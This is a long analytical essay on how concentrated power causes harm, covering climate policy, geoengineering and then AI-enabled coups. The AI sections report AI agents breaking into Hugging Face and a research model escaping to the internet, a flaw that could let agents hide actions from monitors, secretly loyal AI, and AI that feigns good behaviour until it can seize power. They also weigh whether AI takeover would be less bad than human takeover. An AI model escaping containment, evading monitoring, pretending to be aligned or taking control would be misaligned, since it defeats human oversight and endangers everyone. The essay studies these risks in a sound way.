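These cases overrepresent failures, because tests that went badly wrong get books and films, while hundreds that went as predicted are only listed in tables. Governments have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and no other single test caused an international scandal on the scale of Bravo. An estimate of the rate of serious mistakes based on the famous cases would be far too high. Ord warns in his study against relying too heavily on the atomic bomb and suggests looking at other technologies, including some that developed less dramatically, such as semiconductors.

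None of the four cases ended in catastrophe, and in two of them the feared danger turned out not to exist. Physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the Moon was sterile. The four cases are better evidence of how small groups make such decisions than of how often the decisions end badly.

But secrecy also hides failures. The outside world might still be arguing about Sverdlovsk if two pathologists had handed over their samples or the Soviet Union had lasted another twenty years. Restraint is hard to count too, because an official who quietly cancels a dangerous experiment may leave only a memo in a closed archive.

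## Climate damage and harms that build up slowly

Billions of people cause climate change by heating their homes, driving and buying goods from factories that burn coal. No single authority can prevent it, whereas the American government could have cancelled the Bravo test and NASA could have kept the Apollo 11 capsule shut. Even China, which emits the most carbon dioxide (CO2), produces only 32 per cent of the CO2 from fossil fuels, so its government could not stop global warming alone. Climate change is a good test of the amplification claim because the power that does the damage is widely shared.

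### Why emissions can grow while energy gets cleaner

The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya divided emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × (income ÷ population) × (energy ÷ income) × (emissions ÷ energy).

Income here means the economy's total output. The equation, known as the Kaya identity, is true by definition because population, income and energy cancel out. It is useful because small percentage changes in the four factors roughly add up to the percentage change in emissions.

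| Change per year | 1970–2004 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | +1.6% | +0.8% |
| Income per head | +1.8% | +2.3% |
| Energy per unit of income | −1.2% | −1.8% |
| Emissions per unit of energy | −0.2% | −0.9% |
| CO2 emissions from energy | +1.9% | +0.4% |

The older figures come from the UN's panel of climate scientists, the IPCC (2007). Energy efficiency improved by 1.8 per cent in 2025, according to a preliminary estimate in the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025). Energy demand grew by 1.3 per cent, according to OGN's *Solar leads global energy demand growth in 2025, followed by gas*, so income must have grown by about 3.1 per cent. Population grew by roughly 0.8 per cent, so income per head grew by about 2.3 per cent. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts the rise in emissions at 0.4 per cent, so emissions per unit of energy fell by about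 0.9 per cent.

Emissions per unit of energy therefore fell more than four times as fast in 2025 as between 1970 and 2004, but total emissions still rose. Growth in population and income added 3.1 per cent to emissions, while efficiency and cleaner energy together took away 2.7 per cent. To keep total emissions level, emissions per unit of energy would have had to fall by 1.3 per cent. To cut total emissions by 6 per cent a year with the same growth in energy use, emissions per unit of energy would have to fall by about 7 per cent a year, eight times as fast as in 2025.

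Eule (2025) calculates that CO2 emissions have risen by 71 per cent since 1990, and that lower energy use per unit of income prevented 12.4 tonnes of emissions for every tonne that cleaner energy prevented. That ratio covers the whole period and understates how much cleaner energy contributes now. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Global Emissions Grew Much More Slowly Over the Past Decade* attributes the recent slowdown in emissions growth about equally to cleaner energy and efficiency.

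The identity does not show that people would have to become poorer to stop the damage. Its four factors affect one another. Richer families tend to have fewer children, and richer countries can more easily afford to replace coal. But greater efficiency can lead people to use more energy, for example by driving further when a car is cheaper to run.

### Emissions and warming in 2026

Fossil CO2 emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. Much of the expected fall comes from the war with Iran disrupting oil supplies. Peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia will push total CO2 emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. The world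 can emit about 150 billion tonnes more before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years at the current rate.

The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report, published in October, puts total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, about the same as in 2024. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the report projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges for the next decade, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

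Those temperatures could kill more than 10 million people. R. Daniel Bressler (2021) estimated that warming would kill 83 million people by 2100 if it reached 4.1°C, but about 9 million if countries stopped emitting by 2050 and held it to 2.4°C. Current policies lead to warming between those two levels. His estimates are very uncertain because they rely on a few studies, mainly of deaths from heat, and leave out any wars or famines that warming might cause.

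No earlier society had enough power to warm the whole planet, so climate change is strong evidence for the amplification claim. But the wealth from burning fuel also protects people from the weather. The World Meteorological Organization found that deaths from weather disasters fell from over 50,000 a year in the 1970s to fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, largely because of better warnings. These counts miss many deaths from heat, and the protection is weakest in poor countries, which emitted the least.

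### Why governments respond slowly

Suppose that cutting a tonne of CO2 costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, 3 per cent of it in that country. The country gains $6 from the avoided damage and so loses $44 overall, although the world gains $150. Every country can be in the same position, so all of them may wait for the others to cut emissions.

Much of the damage also lies far in the future, and economists usually give future damage less weight than damage today. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $1 million of damage in a century counts as about $52,000 now. At 1 per cent, it counts as about $370,000. Like the Marshall Islanders in 1954, the people who will suffer that damage cannot vote against the governments causing it.

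Haldane expected people to stop harm once it became unbearable. Waiting that long is a poor plan for climate change, because much of the warming lasts for centuries after people burn the fuel.

The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement, for the first time since 2009. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, along with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 countries then refused to accept a text that didn't mention them. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text. In both accounts, which come from opposing camps, the consensus rule let a minority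 stop the rest.

The conference still adopted some narrower decisions. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary pledge that electricity should supply 35 per cent of the energy people use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The pledge does not require the electricity to be clean. Even a full agreement might not have changed emissions much, since no court can make a government keep its climate promises to other countries.

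### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

Some opponents of action on climate change knew that warming was coming. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, collected the forecasts that the oil company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They compared 16 projections with the temperatures that followed and found that 63 to 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the test. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade.

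The study also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, for example, a forecast of 0.15°C misses by a quarter of the actual warming and scores 75 per cent. The company's projections averaged 72 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Senate in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

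In public, the company's leaders stressed how uncertain the science was. Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an oil conference in Beijing in 1997 that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone, and its scientists did publish some of their work in journals.

The study shows what the company knew but cannot measure how much the company's campaign delayed action. Governments had similar forecasts from their own scientists. In 1979, the National Academy of Sciences warned the American government that doubling the CO2 in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Accurate information is a check on power only if people believe it, and a firm with a lot to lose can pay to make them doubt it.

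### Whether dictatorships do better

Since shared power has done so badly here, some writers have suggested concentrating it. David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith argued in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007) that elected politicians will not impose costs on voters for the sake of people not yet born. A ruler who faces no election could raise the price of petrol and wait decades for the benefit. Political scientists call this authoritarian environmentalism.

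China is the best example for the argument that concentrated power can help limit slow-building harms. It accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles, according to the Global Carbon Project. Its government also cut fine-particle air pollution by about 40 per cent in the decade after 2013. The United States, by contrast, has left the Paris climate agreement twice, and its greenhouse gas emissions rose more than any other country's in 2025.

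Bruce Gilley (2012) was less impressed by China's climate policy, and concluded that the system was better at producing policies than results. In 2010 some local officials met their energy targets by cutting off electricity to homes and factories shortly before the deadline. China's solar industry has grown enormously since then, so his judgement may be out of date. But a ruler with few checks does not have to use that freedom to act on climate change. Saudi Arabia's rulers, who also do not face elections, led the countries that blocked any mention of fossil fuels in Antalya.

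Comparisons across many countries do not clearly favour either side. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. Democracies made stronger commitments, such as by ratifying climate treaties sooner, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. Politicians who win votes by promising to protect the climate can lose them if they make fuel more expensive.

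Corruption may be part of the reason. Marina Povitkina's *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change* (2018) compared 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries emitted less CO2 only where corruption was low. Where corruption was high, they emitted no less than dictatorships, perhaps because companies could pay officials to ignore the rules. These are correlations, and corrupt countries differ from less corrupt ones in many other ways. Still, they give little support to the view that the climate would be safer if fewer people held power.

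### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the world's fourth-largest lake in 1960. Soviet planners diverted water from the two rivers that fed it to grow more cotton in the surrounding desert. By 2007 the lake had shrunk to about a tenth of its former area. Fishermen had once caught over 40,000 tonnes a year there, but the industry had collapsed by the early 1980s. Winds blew salt and pesticides from the dry lake bed over nearby towns.

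The planners expected the lake to shrink and judged the cotton worth more than the fish. The people who lived on the lake's shores could not sue the ministry, vote against it or read about the plan in an independent newspaper. Officials in Uzbekistan also reported cotton that nobody had grown, as Chinese officials had done with grain.

Los Angeles shows how much a check can change such a decision. The city dried up Owens Lake in the 1920s, under an elected government, and in 1941 it began taking water from the streams that feed Mono Lake, which lost about half its volume. Local campaigners and birdwatchers went to court, and in 1983 California's Supreme Court ruled that the state had to take the harm to the lake into account. In 1994, more than fifty years after the Mono Lake diversions began, regulators ordered the city to take much less water. The lake has since partly recovered.

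The Aral Sea kept shrinking after Soviet rule ended, because the new governments of Central Asia also depended on irrigation. In 2005 Kazakhstan used World Bank money to finish a dam that kept water in the small northern part, and the fish came back. Kazakhstan was a dictatorship too, so rulers with few checks can repair this kind of damage when it suits them. The much larger southern part has mostly dried up.

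### The ozone layer

Countries that share power have dealt with at least one slow global harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, spent years disputing the evidence. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

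Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs also trap heat, and Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that without the treaty the world would have warmed by about an additional 2.5°C by 2100.

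The treaty's design helped. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join, and rich members paid poor ones to change their factories. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, so one country cannot block the rest as it can at a climate conference. Outsiders can also catch cheats by measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported a suspicious rise in emissions of a banned CFC, and other scientists traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

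But CFCs were a much easier problem than fossil fuels. A few companies made most of them, substitutes were soon available, and skin cancer frightened voters in the rich countries that used them most. The Montreal Protocol shows that many governments can restrain themselves together when doing so is fairly easy.

### Cheaper clean energy

Falling prices for solar panels and batteries have also made it cheaper to limit climate damage. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number installed has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of the original. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik (2021) found that the price of lithium-ion battery cells fell by about 97 per cent between 1991 and 2018.

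Renewable energy gives people more energy and more ability to act, while reducing climate damage. It is the best counterexample to the idea that, if the amplification claim is true, people must give up power to be safe. According to Modern Power Systems, the IEA estimates that clean technologies installed since 2019 now prevent about 3 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions a year, equal to roughly 8 per cent of current emissions from energy. Democracies and a dictatorship both contributed. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a large market for solar panels. Chinese manufacturers then built the factories that brought the price of panels down.

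So far the new technology has slowed the growth of emissions without reversing it. Wind, solar and electric vehicles now cover about two thirds of the growth in energy demand, and fossil fuels cover most of the rest. Cheap clean energy arrived after people had released most of the CO2 that will take the world past 1.5°C.

### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, it threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. The gas formed a haze that reflected sunlight and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Aircraft could create a similar haze on purpose, which is the best-known form of solar geoengineering. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner (2018) estimated that a modest programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

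Cutting emissions costs each country so much that it may leave the job to others, a problem economists call free riding. Solar geoengineering costs so little that one country could cool the planet more than others want, which the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) called the free-driver problem. Suppose five countries would like the planet to be cooler by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5°C. The fifth will add whatever cooling is needed to reach 1.5°C, whether the others do nothing or cool the planet by 0.6°C. The country that wants the most cooling therefore sets the level for everyone, although the average of their wishes is only 0.54°C. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this problem can arise even if no country misjudges anything.

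Weitzman's remedy was to require a large majority before anyone adds more cooling. Suppose that a little too much cooling does a country three times as much harm as a little too little. If q is the share of countries that want more, adding some helps the world as a whole only if

q × 1 > (1 − q) × 3,

which means that q must be above three quarters. In the example, four countries out of five want at least 0.2°C, but only three want more than that, so cooling would stop at 0.2°C.

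Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues (2020) tested Weitzman's theory with volunteers playing for money. Groups cooled their imaginary planet more than was best for them overall, as the theory predicted. When the experimenters also let players cancel each other's cooling, the players spent heavily working against one another and ended up worse off.

In practice, a small country would find it hard to act alone, because the flights would have to continue for years in plain view and stronger countries could impose sanctions or shoot the aircraft down. So the free driver would probably be a great power or a country protected by one.

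Private companies are already working on ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico containing sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. It did not ask the government, which announced a ban on such experiments the following January. Stardust, a company with American and Israeli roots, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell its system to governments. Florida outlawed geoengineering the same year, but no international body has clear authority to decide whether anyone may cool the planet, or by how much.

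Stopping the flights that maintain the haze could be as dangerous as starting them. The haze lasts only a year or two, while the CO2 stays, so if the flights ended suddenly, most of the warming the haze had masked would return within a decade or two. A government that had cooled the planet this way for fifty years could threaten every other country by grounding its aircraft.

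## How advanced AI could remove the limits on rulers

A government that tried to blackmail the world with its geoengineering aircraft would still need pilots, mechanics and guards, who could refuse to help. Rulers have always depended on people like these. Some researchers think advanced AI could end that dependence, and that AI which reliably obeys the people in charge could therefore lead to catastrophe.

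### Whose goals an aligned AI serves

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned system tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is", so the operators could use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung developed his argument in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people.

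This version of the argument depends on the alignment target, the person or group whose goals the AI serves. If the target were a cabinet of nine ministers, the AGI would help them feed the country, but it would also help them starve a province if they wanted to, because the people living there are outside the target and the AGI would give their wishes no weight. If an AGI with goals of its own could overpower humanity, a group that controlled an equally capable system could do the same.

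Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the danger follows from the meaning of alignment alone. If an AI is aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out. This answers the conceptual argument, but a practical problem remains. People want incompatible things, and whoever decides how the AI should weigh them has a great deal of power. Such broad alignment also may not last, because developers can retrain a model to serve someone else, and a small amount of further training can currently undo much of the earlier training.

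Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to turn on people, but too unreliable to carry out a would-be dictator's long, complicated plan. But a partly aligned system might still be controllable enough for a single catastrophic misuse.

People's goals also change, which complicates alignment. Suppose a general wants to defend his country this year and to rule it next year. An AI with static alignment would keep his original goal and go on defending the country, so he could not count on it for a coup. An AI with dynamic alignment would adopt his new goal and help him carry out the coup. But static alignment is also dangerous, because the AI might keep pursuing an old goal after everyone had good reason to abandon it.

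Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that, other things being equal, better alignment makes it less likely that AI acts against everyone's wishes but more likely that someone can misuse it. They consider this a tradeoff to study technique by technique, rather than a strict dilemma. For example, many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, which means that people can correct its goals. A person who takes control of a corrigible system can also change its goals to serve him. Research on robustness may avoid the tradeoff, because it tries to keep an AI's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, which does little to help a person who wants to redirect it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques, and they describe their conclusions as speculative.

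### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 after Romania's army stopped using force against protesters. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that armed robots could remove this check. They think a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The group would not have to automate the whole army, because in past coups a few battalions have been enough when the rest stood aside.

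Replacing many soldiers with copies of one system would also change the odds of a refusal. As an invented example, suppose a ruler orders ten units to fire on a crowd, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If all ten run the same AI, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its training makes it refuse, they will all act alike, and the chance that they obey is 70 per cent. With systems from three independent suppliers, each with the same chance of refusing, it would be 0.7^3, or about 34 per cent. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy from several suppliers.

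Using the same AI in every unit could also protect people. If the AI reliably rejected illegal orders, it would reject them in every unit at once, so no unit would have to refuse alone, and the ruler could not frighten the AI into obeying.

Obedient AI would also save the ruler money. The one-party ruler in the selectorate example had to spend about a tenth of his revenue to keep his supporters loyal. Rivals couldn't buy the loyalty of a system that follows only his orders, so he would keep all his revenue except what the system costs to run. His winning coalition could shrink to the few people who maintain the system. Forethought expects he could eventually replace even them, along with the allies who helped him take power.

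Civil servants could lose their influence in a similar way. Forethought imagines a popular president who replaces officials with AI that puts his directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but their resignations no longer slow him down.

### Strikes, death, information and rivals

A strike works only if someone needs the strikers' labour. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold, as 80,000 Hours points out. Large projects would also need fewer people, so there would be fewer who might object or talk to a journalist. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a similar project using advanced AI might need only a handful.

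80,000 Hours also suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently after his death. Stalin's successors freed prisoners soon after he died, but AI officials built to keep his policies would have left them in the camps. This would require static alignment, in which the ruler fixes the AI's goals in advance, and he would have to trust the AI to interpret them correctly without him. An AI that followed his latest wishes would have nobody to follow once he died, so people could still fight over who inherited control of it.

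Better information might make some rulers less dangerous. If the Chinese government had been able to measure the harvest of 1958 from satellite images, local officials could hardly have exaggerated it so much. But Mao purged Peng Dehuai for telling him the truth, so accurate information helps only if the ruler will act on it. Better information would also help a ruler find his opponents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make surveillance far more extensive and accurate, and think a state might learn to predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

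Ordinary people might find it harder to know what their rulers were doing. If people relied on AI for news and advice, the companies that built it could slant the answers in their own favour, perhaps unintentionally. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of the problem and admits that people may be hard to manipulate.

Foreign armies removed Pol Pot and Saddam Hussein, but they could not remove a ruler whose country was overwhelmingly stronger than the rest. No country now accounts for much more than a quarter of world output. If a country started with a quarter and doubled its output every year while the others grew by 3 per cent, it would produce 99 per cent of world output after about nine years. If it grew by 10 per cent a year instead, reaching that share would take about 87 years, and other countries would have plenty of time to copy its technology. This danger therefore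 depends heavily on how much AI can speed up growth.

Speed could weaken elections and courts too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a president's four-year term would contain forty years of new technology, and the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, believed the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

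### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely. One is that an institution's leader has a workforce of AI systems that openly obey him above everyone else. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. More careful instructions might not be enough, since even judges can disagree about which orders are legal in a constitutional crisis.

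An AI might also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are most likely to arrange this, because they control how the systems are made. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims, but Forethought considers this deception basic. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to add a secret loyalty to a prominent system without anyone noticing. Doing so would become easier if AI did most of the work of developing new AI and few people supervised it.

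The remaining condition is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies have good reason not to release AI that is expert at hacking or designing weapons. But if they restrict access too tightly, a few executives or officials will have abilities that nobody else can match and perhaps nobody else knows about.

Each condition makes the others more likely. An executive whose AI researchers all obeyed him could order them to build secret loyalties into the next system. If his AI was also much better than the auditors' AI, the auditors might not find those loyalties.

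All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons development, which Forethought acknowledged was far beyond the systems of April 2025. Forethought believes safeguards could make the risk very low if governments and companies prepare in time. It wants independent auditors to look for secret loyalties, companies to share their best systems with several outside bodies, and governments to ensure that nobody commands enough military AI to stage a coup. A determined leader might remove some of these safeguards, but he would usually have to do so publicly and before he was strong enough to ignore the reaction.

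### States that stop needing their citizens

People could also lose their influence without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration and courts. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, so a government that wants revenue has a reason to keep people healthy and educated. If AI earned most of the income, that reason would be much weaker.

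This could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that used AI, and a country that kept human analysts might fall behind a rival. Each replacement could seem sensible, and services might improve for a time. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws they no longer fully understood. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose all influence over the economy and the state, and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it. Aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough, because the owners would still be competing.

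This argument has less to do with concentrated power than Forethought's does, because power might pass from people to many AI systems and companies without any individual gaining control. It is closer to the amplification claim because, as with emissions, the harm would come from many separate decisions that nobody coordinates.

The best historical comparison is with rentier states, which rely mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers of these states can ignore most citizens because they do not need to tax them. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth made countries less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such effect in general. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one.

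Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote, so elections can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need. But pensioners have working relatives who also vote, and a government that cut off their support would need human officials and police to deal with the protests. Elections have never been tested in a society where the state needs almost nobody's labour and machines do the policing.

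### Why power might stay distributed

Competition may prevent any small group from getting far ahead. 80,000 Hours suggests that if progress depends less on expensive training, more companies will be able to build leading systems, and customers will have access to them. Forethought instead expects rising costs to reduce the number of competitors, and notes that a government might merge the remaining projects for security. It also thinks an executive or official could misuse his position even if several companies were equally capable.

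Companies can spread AI capabilities by publishing their models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this helps independent researchers and makes power less concentrated, but it also gives many more people the chance to misuse AI. As with the unilateralist's curse, one bad decision among thousands might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

AI may also turn out to be less powerful than these arguments assume. There could be a low limit to how persuasive anything can be, and AI that improves AI might soon run into diminishing returns. Robots that can replace an army may take much longer to build than software that can replace an analyst. These are good reasons not to treat a coup as likely, but inexpensive precautions would still be worth taking.

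People who hold power today will resist losing it. Almost every politician, general and business leader would be worse off if someone else took complete control, so they share an interest in preventing it. But they have to notice the threat in time. Dictators' allies have had the same interest, and some still allowed one small seizure of power after another until they could no longer resist.

A plotter would also have to trust his AI. If he suspected it might turn on him, he might not dare to use it, so unreliable AI offers some protection against misuse. Forethought answers that the most dangerous system would be one that only seemed reliable. The plotter might use it to seize power and then lose that power to the AI.

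The most hopeful objection is that developers can train AI to refuse to help. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares the models to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past tyrants needed. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) found that training small models on material based on this constitution made them better at resisting misuse, although they also refused more harmless requests. The tests involved users trying to trick a model, so they do not show that it would resist a company or government that could retrain it, which is the case that matters most for a coup.

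### Checks on AI developers in late 2026

Events in 2026 tested how far companies can check themselves. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had by then cut the training systems off from the internet and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out.

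The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop work it considers unsafe, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart. Outsiders had a smaller role. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

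On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord. It asks each company to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

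The accord calls for controls that make AI behave "as intended" but doesn't specify whose intentions count. An AI secretly loyal to a company's chief executive would be behaving as that executive intended. The accord lists hacking and biological and chemical threats as areas for monitoring. An auditor could check for all of these serious dangers without asking whether the system favoured one person. The accord also does not restrict how the government itself uses AI.

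Existing law gives the government more power than the accord does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the FTC will compel executives to testify and hand over documents. That could uncover a good deal, although the FTC's job is to protect consumers rather than to prevent coups.

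In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The FTC's chairman is one of its vice chairs and will help it consider whether existing liability law can hold AI companies to account. Because the group is made up of the president's own senior officials, it is badly placed to restrain him, though it may be able to restrain companies.

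The White House and the companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The companies could ask their auditors to look for secret loyalties, as Forethought recommends, but the published deadlines don't require it.

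## Whether human control would be better or worse than the alternatives

Rulers with few checks have a bad record, but that doesn't settle who should control advanced AI, because the alternatives may be worse. One person or a small group could take control of the world, power could stay divided among rival states and companies much as it is now, or AI systems could take control from people altogether. History has many examples of divided power, but near-absolute rulers have controlled only single countries or empires, and AI systems have never been in control.

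### Why an AI takeover might be less bad

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) compared a person using AI to take over the world with an AI taking over for itself. He leaned towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad. He called the note rough and warned that he was less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson's argument starts with training. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often gain by behaving badly when nobody is watching. AI developers reward their models for being helpful, honest and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He thought current models were already nicer and more patient than most people, and he expected the average future AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

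But a person who took over the world would probably be more ruthless and self-obsessed than average, for the same reasons that malevolent people are more likely to become dictators. An AI that took over would also be atypical. Developers try to train AI to accept human control, so a takeover would mean that this part of the training had failed, and the part intended to give the AI good values might have failed too.

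Davidson also notes that people sometimes hurt others out of revenge or because they enjoy it, and he sees little reason for training to produce those motives in AI. An AI with strange goals might take everything people need to live, but it would probably not torture them. He expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though he accepts that a ruler who followed good AI advice could do equally well.

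### How variance changes the comparison

People's values differ, but within a fairly familiar range, since most people like friendship, love and games. Nobody knows the range for future AI, and it could be much wider. Davidson points out that a wider range matters a great deal when only those with the worst values seize power.

Suppose, using invented scores, that an excellent future is worth 100 and a future with nothing of value in it is worth 0. Nine out of ten people would create a future worth 50 if they ruled the world, and the tenth would create one worth 30. Nine out of ten AI systems would create a future worth 80, and the tenth would create one worth 0. The average is 48 for people and 72 for AI systems. But if only those who would create a future worth 30 or less ever seize power, a human takeover leads to a future worth 30 and an AI takeover leads to one worth 0.

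Davidson gives reasons to change both numbers. Some people are far worse than the example assumes. If half of those who seize power are sadists or fanatics whose rule would score −50, worse than an empty future, the human average falls to −10. The AI average may be too low, because even an AI with good values might seize power in order to promote human welfare. If half of AI takeovers were of this kind and scored 80, the AI average would rise to 40.

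Nobody knows the real scores, and modest changes to them reverse the answer. Davidson thinks that, on balance, considering only systems that take over should make people more worried about AI.

He also had doubts about future training. Developers were running out of internet text, so he expected them to train later systems largely on tasks such as programming, scored by computer. That rewards an AI for getting things done, whether or not it is kind. An AI with a drive to get things done might fill the future with efficient activity that nobody values. Davidson suggested training programming systems in simulated companies, where they would have to treat colleagues and customers well.

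### Pretence, extinction and recovery

Readers of the forum LessWrong debated the note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Several thought that whether human takeover would be worse depended on how hard alignment is. Even an AI that took over would probably be fairly decent if alignment is easy. But if it is hard, good behaviour in training may reveal little about an AI's goals, because a capable AI with almost any goal would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

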